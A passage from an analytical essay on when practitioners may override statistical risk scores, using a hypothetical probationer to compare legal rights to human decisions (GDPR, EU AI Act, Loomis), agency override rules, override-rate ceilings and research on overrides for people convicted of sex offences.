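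The case for giving practitioners the final say depends largely on why structure helps, and Viljoen and colleagues found in 2021 that no one had adequately tested this. If a tool helps by making assessors look at the right facts, structured professional judgement keeps that benefit, and an officer would lose little by departing from the total. But if it helps by giving each fact the right weight, every departure puts the benefit at risk. A tool might also help by protecting assessors from their first impressions. An officer who forms a view of Hale at their first meeting and then looks for reasons to change his level would lose that protection.

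### Choices that no formula can make

Part of the case for professional discretion is that someone has to decide how much risk is too much, which is not a question of prediction. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) calls cut-offs "ultimately arbitrary" because a person just below one is almost identical to a person just above it. The paper describes a tool used by police in Durham, England, from 2018 to 2021, whose designers deliberately accepted more overestimates of risk to have fewer underestimates. That was a judgement about which mistake is worse, and a reasonable person might make it differently when the consequence is an offer of help rather than a night in a cell.

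Police officers also have aims besides preventing reoffending. Kent and colleagues mention the effect of bail conditions on someone's job or education. They add that officers may feel unable to depart from a tool even when they have good reason to, such as when a gang is targeting the person they are assessing.

This doesn't mean each officer should settle these questions alone. If one officer thinks missing a dangerous person is ten times worse than restricting a harmless one, and a colleague thinks it is twice as bad, two men like Hale will get different levels for reasons unrelated to either of them. An agency can make such choices once and publish them. Kent and colleagues conclude that every tool should allow a professional override, but that officers should use it only for circumstances the tool doesn't capture and should document their reasons.

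### The right to a human decision

The legal argument for giving officers the final decision doesn't depend on their predicting risk well. Several laws and court rulings are meant to prevent scores alone from deciding people's cases, but their requirements differ.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. An organisation relying on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

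Article 22 does not mention overrides. Under official guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, however, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision, and an organisation cannot avoid the rule by having someone routinely sign off results. In effect, Article 22 requires that someone be able to depart from the score, but does not require them to have a particular reason for doing so. Article 22 covers hospitals and most child protection work. Police and probation services come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.

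In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even when the lender formally makes the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for details of how it had reached her score, and it withheld most of them as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions, but a German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

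The judgment changed how seriously a court will take the existing power to override a score, but it created no new power to override and no duty to give reasons. If an agency tells people that its staff make the final decision, but staff almost always follow the score, the score may legally count as the decision. A low override rate alone cannot settle whether it does, because the rate may be low simply because the score is good. But the agency should be able to show that staff considered each case.

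Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act comes closest to explicitly requiring an override. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for their own tendency to trust the output too much, and decide to "disregard, override or reverse" it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes tools that police or probation services use to assess whether someone will reoffend. Whether a simple points scale like the PCRA would count as AI is debatable.

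Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to override its output, but it doesn't require them to give a reason when they do. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, whether or not anyone overrode the output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as predicting reoffending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

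Britain loosened its limits on automated decisions when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means in most cases, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The police version lets a force withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that a person reconsiders the decision as soon as is practicable. Reconsidering a decision is pointless without the authority to change it, so the Act implies a power to override the score, though often only after it has taken effect, and doesn't require a reason for the override.

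The leading American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting. His presentence report included scores from the commercial tool COMPAS, which rated him a high risk. The judge referred to the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a formula its owner kept secret, and that he had a right to a sentence based on his own case rather than on group statistics.

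The defendant lost, but the court limited how Wisconsin judges may use COMPAS scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score may not be the determining factor in whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. Reports containing the scores must carry written warnings about the tool's weaknesses. The court cited guidance under which corrections staff were expected to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases and encouraged to override it when they did. The court expected judges to use similar discretion.

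*Loomis* therefore requires that the judge be free to set the score aside. The judge must also explain which factors other than the score support the sentence, whether or not the judge agrees with COMPAS. Agencies normally ask for reasons only from staff who depart from the score. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts and concerns sentencing, so it would not help Hale, who is under federal supervision.

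### Whose power the law protects

These laws give the second position less support than they appear to. The right to human intervention belongs to the person with the score, who would mainly use it to challenge an unfavourable result. Because the right is designed to protect Hale, it is an odd basis for his officer's authority to raise his risk level.

The laws also do not require the frontline practitioner to make the decision. A manager or a review panel with real authority could satisfy all of them. The laws also concern the decision more than the recorded risk level. An agency could forbid its staff to change anyone's risk level, as Helmus recommends, and still comply by having a person decide how much supervision each case needs after reading the score and all the other information. Even Article 14 is satisfied if the overseer can disregard the output. The laws do exclude a system in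 which the score determines the consequence and nobody can change it.

Whether practitioners should have the final decision is part of an old legal dispute between rules, which are predictable, and standards, which leave room for individual circumstances. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) modelled more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in the Texas county that includes Houston, to see how often they used that discretion. Simple formulas reproduced most of the decisions, but between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's decisions fitted none of the good models. When the researchers read the records for a sample of these, every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or details of the case that the magistrate had mentioned but the database did not contain. This suggests that the unusual decisions were not random, though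 a magistrate can have a reason for a decision without it being right.

### Green's objection

Laws like these assume that a person who can correct an algorithm's mistakes will often do so. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviewed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement.

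Green argues that all three approaches require people to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, which they mostly do badly. In the experiments and field studies he cites, people often accept poor advice and reject good advice, and showing them an explanation of the algorithm's output does not reliably help. He considers the policies harmful as well as ineffective, because a government can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the official who failed to intervene takes the blame rather than the people who chose and built the system.

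Green does not want agencies to follow scores automatically, although his work might seem to support opponents of overrides. If an algorithm needs constant human correction to be acceptable, he doubts that the agency should be using it. He would require the agency to justify its use in advance, produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

One reply is that human involvement has purposes besides correcting predictions. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person in the process may also be there to give reasons, take responsibility or protect the dignity of the individual concerned. Hale may reasonably want to put his side to someone who can act on it, even if that person is no better than the PCRA at predicting whether he will be arrested. This is the strongest form of the legal argument,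 because it holds even if practitioners forecast poorly. But it justifies a hearing more readily than a change of level, since a mistaken upward override would leave Hale worse off even if he had been treated with dignity.

Another reply is that some mistakes are much easier to correct than others. Manchanda and colleagues think people will always be needed when an algorithm is wrong, when a case has unusual circumstances, and when the data about someone are incorrect. An officer doesn't need to be good at prediction to see that a conviction on Hale's record belongs to another Peter Hale. Green's evidence is strongest against asking people to improve on a risk estimate, and much weaker against asking them to check facts. However, even the strictest opponents of overrides accept correcting the facts, so this reply supports human review but not the power to override a score when the facts are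 right.

Oversight may also fail because agencies do it badly. The AI Act's provisions on training, authority and over-reliance reflect the hope that agencies can do it better. Kent and colleagues would have oversight bodies track how often staff override a tool, and in which direction, to detect when the arrangement stops working. Green could accept all of this as long as the evidence came first. Under his test, Hale's agency would have to show that its officers' overrides do more good than harm before telling Hale that an officer's final say protects him from a mistaken score.

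## Adjustment under written rules: reasons, directions, limits and approvers

Under the third position, Hale's officer may change his risk level, but only under rules the agency wrote before his case came up. The rules may cover who can propose an override, which reasons count, whether a level can go down as well as up, how far it can move and who must approve the change. Supporters hope such rules will allow overrides in genuine broken-leg cases while preventing most of the mistaken exceptions that Meehl expected. Agencies' rules differ a good deal, so what an officer can do in a case like Hale's depends on the agency.

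### What agencies want from their rules

One purpose of an override is to account for information the score misses. The Oregon Department of Corrections' *Risk Assessment*, a state rule for people under community supervision, describes the override as a way to address risk factors that the instruments may leave out. Cohen and colleagues explain the federal rule similarly, saying that an officer investigating a case may learn things about the person that a score cannot capture.

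Agencies also want staff to treat similar cases alike. Oregon set up three standard supervision levels to give the state a baseline of consistency, and it expects the instrument to determine the level in most cases. A draft policy in Minnesota has the same purpose. In child protection, Los Angeles County's children's services department (DCFS) uses the Structured Decision Making (SDM) tools partly to make assessments more consistent within and between counties. It also tells social workers that the tools don't make decisions for them.

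These aims conflict, because every exception gives staff another chance to treat similar people differently. MHS, which publishes the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a widely used successor to Andrews and Bonta's earlier inventory, calls the override a compromise. Its *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* accepts that formulas generally predict better than people, but keeps the override because a review published in 2000 found a small number of studies in which people did better.

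A few favourable studies are a weak reason for allowing overrides, since an officer can't use them to identify which current cases are exceptions. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also argues that tools combined with professional judgement are generally more accurate than judgement alone. This supports giving officers a tool, but not letting them override it.

### The rules side by side

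The table compares four sets of probation rules and one from child protection. The federal entry follows the judiciary's 2014 policy guide as Cohen and colleagues described it in 2016, before the four risk levels became five colour bands. The Oregon text was current in September 2024. The Minnesota Department of Corrections' *Statewide Risk and Needs Assessment Policy* is a draft with no effective date. San Luis Obispo County Probation Department's *LS/CMI General/Override Procedure* (2019) is a more detailed procedure from a single Californian county. The last two rows come from California's SDM manual for assessing families after a report of abuse or neglect.

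| Rule | Who proposes | Accepted reasons | Direction | How far | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal probation | Officer | A listed category, or a full written justification | Up or down | One or more levels | Supervising officer, for every override |
| Oregon | Assessing officer | Factors from listed tools, a special designation, written agency policy, or unavailability for supervision | Up or down | No stated limit | Nobody under the state rule; counties may require a supervisor |
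| Minnesota (draft) | Not specified | Factors the assessment does not reflect, with a stated rationale | Up or down | No stated limit | Approval required, approver not named |
| San Luis Obispo County | Deputy probation officer | An open list of examples, with a justification | Up or down | One or more levels | Supervising deputy probation officer |
| California SDM, discretionary | Social worker | Conditions that affect risk and that the items miss, in writing | Up only | One level | Supervisor |
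| California SDM, policy | Social worker | Four listed reasons | Up only | Straight to "very high" | Supervisor |

In Maine, a regional administrator or someone the administrator designates makes the decision. Hale's officer would therefore need a supervisor's consent in the federal system, might not need anyone's in Oregon, and would need the administrator's or designee's in Maine.

### Which reasons count

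Requirements to give a reason vary widely. Federal officers explain discretionary overrides in their own words, often at length. This lets them describe unusual cases properly but makes their reasons hard to compare. Cohen and colleagues had to use text-mining software to sort 3,121 explanations into groups, and about a tenth still did not fit any group.

A supervising officer had to approve every discretionary override, but requiring approval and a written justification evidently did not confine officers to facts the score had missed. The software found that officers cited substance abuse in 35% of these overrides, failure to comply in 17%, employment in 12% and criminal history in 11%, sometimes giving several reasons for one person. The PCRA already scores all four. Officers also mentioned electronic or other location monitoring in 13% and fines and similar debts in 10%, which the researchers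 thought had more to do with officers' workload than with the risk of a new arrest.

Some of these reasons are defensible. The PCRA gives one point for a current drug or alcohol problem, and an officer may know that a person's problem is far worse than most. But MHS warns against "double dipping," in which an assessor raises the overall risk level because they think a section of the tool gives a problem too little weight. To justify adding weight, the officer needs evidence that the person's problem is unusual even among people who scored the point. MHS would rather the officer treat the problem than raise the score.

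Oregon restricts the reasons much more tightly. The officer must select the single most appropriate category on a screen and add a comment. Unless the reason is a special designation, agency policy or unavailability, the override must draw on a risk factor identified by another listed tool, such as the LS/CMI or an instrument for assessing domestic violence. This rule suits Oregon's first score, the Public Safety Checklist, which relies mainly on fixed facts that a computer can process automatically. An Oregon officer may use an override to take account of someone's job or friends, while a federal officer would already have scored the job in the PCRA. Because an Oregon override may add ordinary information rather than identify an exception, comparing the two systems' override rates would be misleading.

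Oregon's list also has a drawback. The formula leaves out a fact like the broken leg because it is rare, and every other tool may leave it out for the same reason. If Oregon were supervising Hale, his officer could probably record the old partner as a bad influence, since the LS/CMI has a section on companions. But the important part of the sister's report is that the two men are planning a particular fraud, and the officer would have to describe that unusual fact as a common one to fit it into the rule.

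Oregon lets officers change a person's level for some reasons unrelated to risk: the person is in custody, has absconded, is in residential treatment or is in a hospice. This is a sensible way to manage officers' time, since planning frequent meetings with someone already in jail would be wasteful. But the adjusted level is then no longer a forecast, so anyone testing whether Oregon's overrides improve prediction would have to remove these cases first.

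San Luis Obispo takes a middle course by listing example reasons for an adjustment while allowing officers to use others. The examples include a danger to the public or to officers, serious mental illness, information from police or treatment providers, and a victim who still lives with the person threatening them. The county also accepts a current or past offence that causes substantial concern, but says this does not cover whole categories such as sex offences. Only one example clearly supports a downward adjustment, and it applies when fixed factors such as criminal history remain high but changeable factors have improved. An officer could use it for a man with a long record who has been sober and working for several years.

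Minnesota's draft lets an agency use the result of a supplementary tool to override the LS/CMI level, but only if at least two validation studies found that the tool had an AUC of 0.64 or more. The agency must also train assessors and use the tool's latest version. A result from a tested instrument is easier to check than a hunch. But the AUC requirement doesn't address whether the second tool adds anything to the first, which is the most relevant question. A supplementary tool that mostly counted prior convictions could easily reach 0.64 while only repeating information already in the LS/CMI score.

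Agencies can also record a promising fact without yet letting it change anyone's risk level. California's SDM assessment includes supplemental items that workers answer for every family but that don't affect the score. Researchers use the answers when they check the tool, every five to seven years. The federal PCRA has 38 unscored items alongside 25 scored ones, and the Administrative Office may start scoring some of them if they predict new arrests. If officers keep citing the same reason for overrides, an agency could add it as an unscored item and find out whether they are right. This works for common facts but not for true "broken-leg" exceptions, which are too rare to test.

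### How far and how long

California sets the tightest limit on how far a worker can move a risk level. A social worker who thinks the score is too low can raise a family from low to moderate or from moderate to high, but not from low to high. The final level is the highest of the scored level, the discretionary level and any policy level, so an override cannot place a family below its scored level.

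The one-level limit on discretionary overrides matters most between moderate and high risk. When the separate safety assessment finds the children safe, the manual recommends closing the case at low or moderate risk, and opening it or referring the family to services at high or very high risk. A worker can therefore change the recommendation for a safe family by raising its risk level from moderate to high. A worker worried about a low-risk family can raise the level only to moderate, which does not change the recommendation, although it may affect how often workers visit if the agency opens a case for another reason.

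A policy override can move the same family three levels, from low to very high. The rule lets a category the agency chose in advance change the risk level much more than anything the worker has learned about the family. An agency can reasonably argue that it has thought harder about its list than a busy worker can think about one case. But Meehl's argument for exceptions was about unusual facts in individual cases, and by that argument a worker who finds such a fact should be able to change the level at least as much as the list can.

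The federal rule lets an officer propose a change of more than one level. A larger change is accurate only for people at much higher risk, so a rule might require stronger evidence for one. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the federal rule requires the same justification for a change of any size.

Rules can also limit an override's duration. In San Luis Obispo, an officer may ask for a temporary change of up to 90 days to deal with a specific risk, stabilise the case or find out whether to score the person again. The supervisor enters an expiry date in the case system. In Oregon, an override instead lasts until circumstances change enough to warrant a reassessment, or until removing it is justified and consistent with public safety, so someone has to notice when the original reason no longer applies.

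A time-limited override would suit Hale's case well because it would cover the weeks his officer needs to check the sister's report. If the officer found no sign of a new fraud, Hale would return to low risk without having to persuade anyone that he was harmless. But a temporary override is easy to approve because it seems to do little harm, and repeated renewals could make it permanent in practice. A rule could prevent this by requiring new evidence for each renewal.

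### Who has to agree

Under most of these rules, the officer's immediate supervisor approves overrides. Under San Luis Obispo's rules, the officer emails a request with a justification and a recommended level. A supervisor who agrees changes the level in the case system and records the supporting facts. Otherwise, the supervisor must reply with reasons. Because only the supervisor enters the change, an officer has less opportunity to override first and seek approval afterwards.

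The duty to explain a refusal is unusual and useful. Under most rules, an officer must justify an exception but a supervisor can turn it down without giving a reason, which makes refusal the easier choice. With reasons from both officers and supervisors, the county could later compare the overrides it approved with those it refused and check whether supervisors had approved the right ones.

Minnesota's draft requires approval but does not specify who must give it. An agency could comply by assigning the job to a senior manager or to the practitioner's colleague. Oregon lets each county decide whether to require a supervisor's approval. Leaving this open is odd, because both states want consistent assessment across many local agencies. Two people with the same score and the same facts could end up at different levels because a supervisor in one person's county refused approval.

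An approver also sees only the cases that officers bring forward. If Hale's officer dismisses the sister's report when a colleague would have proposed an override, the supervisor never learns that there was a decision to make. Requiring approval lets supervisors block poor overrides, but to find missing ones they would also need to review a sample of cases in which nobody proposed a change. Whether approval improves the overrides that officers do propose is a separate empirical question.

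### Discretion after the risk level

Some agencies have staff keep the calculated risk level but let them decide how to act on it. Under the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *Structured Decision Making Safety and Risk Assessments*, social workers use the level that the tool calculates, then consult a supervisor and decide what to do about the case based on that level, the safety assessment, the investigation findings and their own expertise. A low-risk case may stay open because a threat to the child remains unresolved, and a high-risk case may close because the worker finds that the family has made significant progress on past problems.

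California similarly lets workers be more lenient than the tool recommends, although they may not lower a family's risk level. A worker may decline to open a case for a high-risk family that receives suitable help from community services. The worker must explain the departure and, if the help is not yet in place, make sure that the family has an appointment. The family's risk level stays high in the record.

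This arrangement resembles what Helmus proposes for the Static-99R. It preserves the original forecast and shows that the worker disagreed about the response, not necessarily about the risk. The recorded level may still harm the person being assessed, because another agency that later reads "high risk" in the file may never see why the first agency closed the case.

Staff also have to distinguish disagreement with a score from an error in the assessment. Los Angeles County DCFS reports that the most common mistake with its risk assessment is assessing the wrong household, for example the mother's when the allegation concerns the father's. This often produces a low or moderate level and a recommendation to close the case. Raising the level by one would hide the mistake, and the form would still describe the wrong household. The worker should complete a new assessment for the right household.

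### Spanish police and the ban on lowering a level

In Spain's VioGén system, police may raise the calculated risk level but not lower it. The system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more violence. An officer answers a questionnaire about the violence, the suspect and the woman's circumstances, and the system calculates a risk level. That level determines the protection police must provide, which at the higher levels can include frequent checks on her safety and on the suspect's whereabouts.

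The 2019 protocol, which governed VioGén until Spain introduced a revised system in 2025, let officers raise the calculated level but not lower it. The level could still fall when officers repeated the assessment, which they had to do at set intervals, soonest for the women at greatest risk. The repeat assessment used a second questionnaire that also covered what had happened since the first. An officer who thought the first result was too high therefore had to wait for new facts before the level could be lowered.

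The VioGén protocol and California's SDM manual both prohibited downward overrides, but the VioGén protocol put more weight on the next assessment. This makes its ban less rigid than it first appears, and also means the ban works only if reassessments happen on time. If a police station falls behind, women whose danger has passed keep receiving protection that others may need more urgently.

An upward-only rule is easiest to defend when a missed danger could be fatal and excessive caution mainly takes up police time. It is harder to defend for Hale, because unnecessary supervision restricts him and can put a violation on his record. Even in Spain, excessive caution is a problem when officers are scarce. If officers raised every doubtful case to high, police stations could no longer use the level to decide whom to protect first.

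### Liver transplants and review by other doctors

American liver transplant centres use the MELD score to estimate from blood tests how likely a patient is to die within about three months without a transplant. Scores run from 6 to 40, and a higher score generally means higher priority for a donated liver. The score works badly for some patients. For example, someone with liver cancer may have fairly normal blood results and a low score, even though the cancer could soon spread too far for a transplant to help.

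The patient's transplant centre can request an exception, which gives the patient a higher score than the blood tests produced. The national transplant network has written standard criteria for several conditions, including many liver cancers, and patients who meet them can receive an exception without individual review. Other requests go to the National Liver Review Board, which in 2019 replaced regional boards that had approved similar requests at different rates. Randomly assigned transplant doctors from around the country vote on each request. The centre can appeal against a refusal, and it must normally renew an exception every 90 days.

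The standard criteria resemble a policy override and the individual requests a discretionary one, but the approvers are independent of the person asking. Hale's supervisor works in the same office as his officer, knows how hard the officer works and may share the blame if Hale offends. A transplant doctor reviewing a stranger's case from another centre has none of these ties. The doctor also understands the medicine, which a general manager might not.

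Independence matters more for livers because a mistaken exception harms other patients. Every patient who moves up the list moves ahead of someone else, and the centre making the request has no duty to that other person. Doctors are right to push hard for their own patients, so someone else has to protect the others. The network also limits exceptions by usually setting an adult's exception score a few points below the median score at which recent patients received transplants, so that an exception doesn't automatically put a patient ahead of the sickest people on the list.

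Probation has a weaker version of the same problem. When an officer raises Hale's level, the extra hours must be taken from other work, perhaps from supervising a high-risk person on the same caseload. No probation rule in the table requires the approver to consider who would lose those hours. Liver exceptions justify the effort of random review because each decision can determine whether someone lives. In probation, random review by officers from other districts might be worth trying for the biggest changes of level, but it would be slow and expensive for the thousands of small ones.

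### Lenders and the two kinds of exception

Banks have long overridden credit scores. A higher credit score means a lower risk, and a lender typically approves applicants above a cut-off and rejects those below it. US lenders and bank regulators distinguish a low-side override, which approves someone below the cut-off, from a high-side override, which rejects someone above it. They track the two separately because a combined count would hide which problem a lender has. Too many low-side overrides can mean that staff are making bad loans, while too many high-side overrides can mean that they are turning away good customers or treating some groups unfairly.

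Low-side overrides are also easier to check than high-side ones. When a loan officer approves someone below the cut-off, the bank later sees whether that person repays. Suppose the cut-off is 620 and the bank makes 500 exceptions for applicants between 600 and 619. If 4% of them default, the same as among ordinary borrowers between 620 and 639, the officers seem to have chosen well. If 12% default, the exceptions are costing the bank money. The bank cannot run the same test on high-side overrides, because a rejected applicant has no loan from the bank to repay. It can only look for indirect evidence, such as how the applicant managed a loan from another lender.

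The imbalance is less severe in probation, since researchers can at least see whether someone is arrested again after an upward override. Probation agencies could still record upward and downward overrides separately, as the bank does, because a single override rate doesn't show direction. A rate of 10% could consist entirely of upward changes or of equal numbers in each direction.

American lending law also gives rejected applicants a right to know the main reasons. If a loan officer rejects an applicant whose score was high enough, the bank cannot cite a low score and must give the reasons the officer actually relied on. In Oregon and San Luis Obispo, the explanation of an override goes to the case file and the supervisor. If the explanation were wrong, Hale could do more than the supervisor to correct it. He might be able to show, for instance, that his old partner has been in prison since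 last year. An agency would need an exception for cases in which disclosure would endanger an informant, and Hale's sister might well want that protection.

### Ceilings on the override rate

Besides setting rules for each case, an agency can monitor its overall override rate. According to MHS, the LS/CMI manual advises assessors to override in fewer than 10% of cases. Under Minnesota's draft, agencies must track overrides and should investigate further if the rate exceeds 10%. The guidance that the court cited in *Loomis* gave 10% as the share of cases in which staff could be expected to disagree with the tool.

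MHS cites the manual for the 10% figure but cites no study showing that accuracy falls above it. Some tool developers suggest a limit of 2 to 3%, which is closer to Meehl's view that clinicians should overrule a formula very rarely and assumes that nearly every case is ordinary. Neither figure can be right for every tool, because an agency whose score leaves out employment, drugs and family will see more cases where the score misses important facts than an agency whose score includes them.

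A ceiling on overrides limits both the damage from poor judgement and the benefit from good judgement. In the earlier example of a score that is right about 700 of 1,000 people, 100 overrides chosen at random would lose about 40 correct predictions. A 3% ceiling would allow only 30 overrides and cut that loss to about 12. But if every override corrected a mistake, the ceiling would cut the gain from 100 correct predictions to 30. A ceiling is therefore a sensible precaution for an agency that doesn't yet know how good its officers' overrides are, though it would be better to find out.

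Whether an agency stays within a ceiling also depends heavily on which overrides it counts. The overall rates in the two federal studies are just above and just below a 10% limit. Under a 3% limit on discretionary overrides alone, the first study's rate would be too high using the officers' own labels but within the limit after the researchers reclassified the cases, even though the officers' judgements were the same. An agency could therefore meet its target by adding a common reason for discretionary overrides to its list of policy overrides.

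Actual override rates vary even with the same tool. MHS describes a study of 15,744 people in Quebec, where assessors used the LS/CMI override in 4.1% of cases, and another study in which the rate was 15% even among people who had not committed sexual offences. The second rate exceeded the manual's limit, but the rates alone don't show which assessors used the override better, because the people assessed and the local rules may have differed.

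An office's average can also hide one unusual officer. Suppose ten officers each supervise 100 people. Nine override two cases each and the tenth overrides 80, for a total of 98 out of 1,000. The office's override rate is below 10%, but one officer has practically stopped using the tool. Checking each officer's rate would reveal this, although an officer with a small caseload can exceed 10% by chance. With 40 cases and a long-run override rate of 8%, that would happen about one time in five.

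For these reasons, Minnesota's use of 10% as a signal to investigate is better than a strict cap. Under a cap, an officer who had used up the year's allowance by October would have to ignore a genuine broken-leg case in November. Investigators can read the files, separate upward from downward changes, and check whether the reasons concern facts already counted in the score. If many officers are overriding for the same good reason, the agency should consider changing the tool. The draft has no similar investigation for rates close to zero, although such a rate could mean that officers have stopped looking for exceptions or have learned to adjust the items instead.

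## Overrides for particular groups

About two thirds of the federal overrides that Cohen and colleagues examined in 2016 were policy overrides, which depended on a category the person belonged to rather than an unusual fact the officer had discovered. Suppose Peter Hale had been convicted of downloading sexual images of children instead of fraud. His score could still have been 5, because no PCRA item concerns sexual offences, but his officer would probably have moved him straight from low to high risk.

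Meehl's broken-leg argument can't justify a rule like this, because the category isn't rare. Thousands of people under federal supervision have a conviction for a sex offence, and researchers can check how often they are arrested again. Agencies therefore need another reason to change the risk level of a whole category. They may think the score predicts the wrong outcome for the group, that a new offence would do more harm, or that officers need time to investigate. Changing the risk level is rarely the best way to address any of these concerns.

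### The categories in use

Sex offences accounted for 72% of the federal policy overrides in the 2016 study, severe mental illness for 16% and persistent violence for 12%. The remaining category, young people with long criminal histories, made up 0.3%. The PCRA already gives points for age, prior arrests and violent offences, so raising a young person's level because of a long record largely counts the same facts twice.

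The case for an override is stronger for severe mental illness, since the PCRA has no item for it. But a person with severe mental illness may need treatment rather than closer monitoring. Among people scored as low risk, 31% of those with a policy override for something other than a sex offence received treatment under a probation contract, compared with 10% of those with no override. An agency could arrange that treatment without an override.

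The arrest figures also suggest that officers moved people in these smaller categories too far. Of those raised to high, 19% had a new arrest within a year, compared with 32% of people whose scores put them at high and 21% of those who stayed at moderate. Closer supervision may have prevented some arrests, but these figures fit a moderate rating better than a high one.

California's SDM assessment for child protection has a different list of overrides. A family is rated "very high" regardless of its score if a sexual abuser is likely to have access to the child, if a child has been deliberately injured and either the child is very young or the injury is severe, or if a caregiver's abuse or neglect has ever caused a child's death. According to the manual, these categories reflect how serious the incident was and how vulnerable the child is. A family can therefore be rated "very high" without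 being especially likely to come to the agency's attention again.

### How assessors treat sex offences

Assessors raise risk levels far more often for people with sex offences than for others, even when using their own judgement. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) covers Canadian adults assessed with the LS/CMI. Assessors overrode the level for 35.1% of the 1,905 people convicted of sex offences and 15.1% of the 24,245 others. The overrides made the levels less accurate, especially for people convicted of sex offences, whose levels assessors raised excessively. Characteristics unrelated to risk also influenced the changes.

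Schmidt, Sinclair and Thomasdóttir (2016), in *Predictive validity of the youth level of service/case management inventory*, found a similar gap among young people. Probation officers overrode the risk level for 74.0% of those with sexual offences and 41.6% of those with other offences. Every override raised the level, and prediction got worse for the overridden young people in both groups.

| Study | People assessed | Overridden, sex offences | Overridden, other offences | Direction |
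|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormith and colleagues | 26,150 Canadian adults | 35.1% | 15.1% | Mostly up |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 389 young Canadians | 74.0% | 41.6% | All up |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2016 | 58,524 people under US federal supervision | 77% | About 7% | 98% up |

The federal gap is the widest, as one would expect from an agency whose policy listed sex offences. But the Canadian figures suggest that officers would still treat these cases differently if the category were removed from the list. *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* found the same tendency where overrides were much rarer. Officers changed the risk level for 10.8% of 1,259 young people, and were more likely to do so for younger ones with a sexual or violent offence.

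One possible reason is that officers don't know which facts predict another sexual offence. Sinclair (2011), in *Community Supervision of Adolescents who Commit a Sexual Offence*, surveyed youth probation officers in Ontario, which had no required tool for assessing this risk. When asked to identify the risk factors, the officers were right 57% of the time on average. Sinclair also cites a review that advised against using two alarming facts, a young person's denial of the offence and lack of empathy for the victim, as signs of risk, because studies had produced contradictory results.

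### When the score predicts the wrong outcome

The PCRA estimates the chance of any new arrest, while an officer supervising someone convicted of a sex offence mainly fears another sex offence. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2020 that the PCRA predicts general and violent reoffending among people convicted of sex offences, many of whom have lower arrest rates than other people under supervision. Many officers have wrongly doubted that a general tool works for this group.

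The PCRA is worse at predicting new sexual offences, but this isn't true of every general tool. In Wormith and colleagues' study, the LS/CMI had an AUC of 0.74 for sexual reoffending, close to its 0.77 for reoffending of any kind. *Validation and examination of the Ohio Youth Assessment System*, a study of 3,235 young people, found that Ohio's general tool also predicted sexual reoffending, and that overrides made it less accurate. An agency should test its score on the outcome it cares about before assuming the score fails to predict it.

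If the score does fail that test, moving everyone in the group to the top level won't fix it, because the levels then hardly rank people at all. That is why the adjusted levels of people with federal sex offence overrides had an AUC of only 0.51. A specialised tool is better because it can still distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people within the group.

The federal system uses the Static-99R where it can. According to Cohen (2023), in *Building a Risk Tool for Persons Placed on Federal Post-Conviction Supervision*, only about one in five people supervised for offences involving sexual images of children has a valid score, because the instrument requires a charge or conviction for a sexual offence involving contact with a victim. When someone has scores from both the Static-99R and another risk tool, the officer must follow whichever tool recommends closer supervision.

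Always taking the higher of two tools' results is cautious, but it is not necessarily the most accurate way to combine them. *The RRASOR, Static-99R and Static-2002R All Add Incrementally to the Prediction* (2011) compared three specialised scales in 20 samples totalling 7,491 people. Nearly all the scales added predictive information to the others. But among people with the same scores on the other scales, a high score on the RRASOR, the weakest of the three, was associated with a lower risk of violent and general reoffending. A rule that always takes the higher result cannot use this information.

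The federal system tried to develop its own tool for the people with no Static-99R score. It began with the CPORT, a seven-item Canadian instrument for men convicted of offences involving sexual images of children. The CPORT had an AUC of 0.74 in its development sample of 266 men, but only 0.63 for those with no other kind of offence. In a federal pilot, about 20 trained officers scored 195 people from their files. The officers often couldn't find the information they needed, such as whether a collection contained more images of boys than of girls. Only nine of the 195 committed another sexual offence, and the AUC was 0.54. The agency then tried text-mining software, machine learning and a larger sample of 5,768 men. Cohen reports that none of these efforts produced a tool officers could use.

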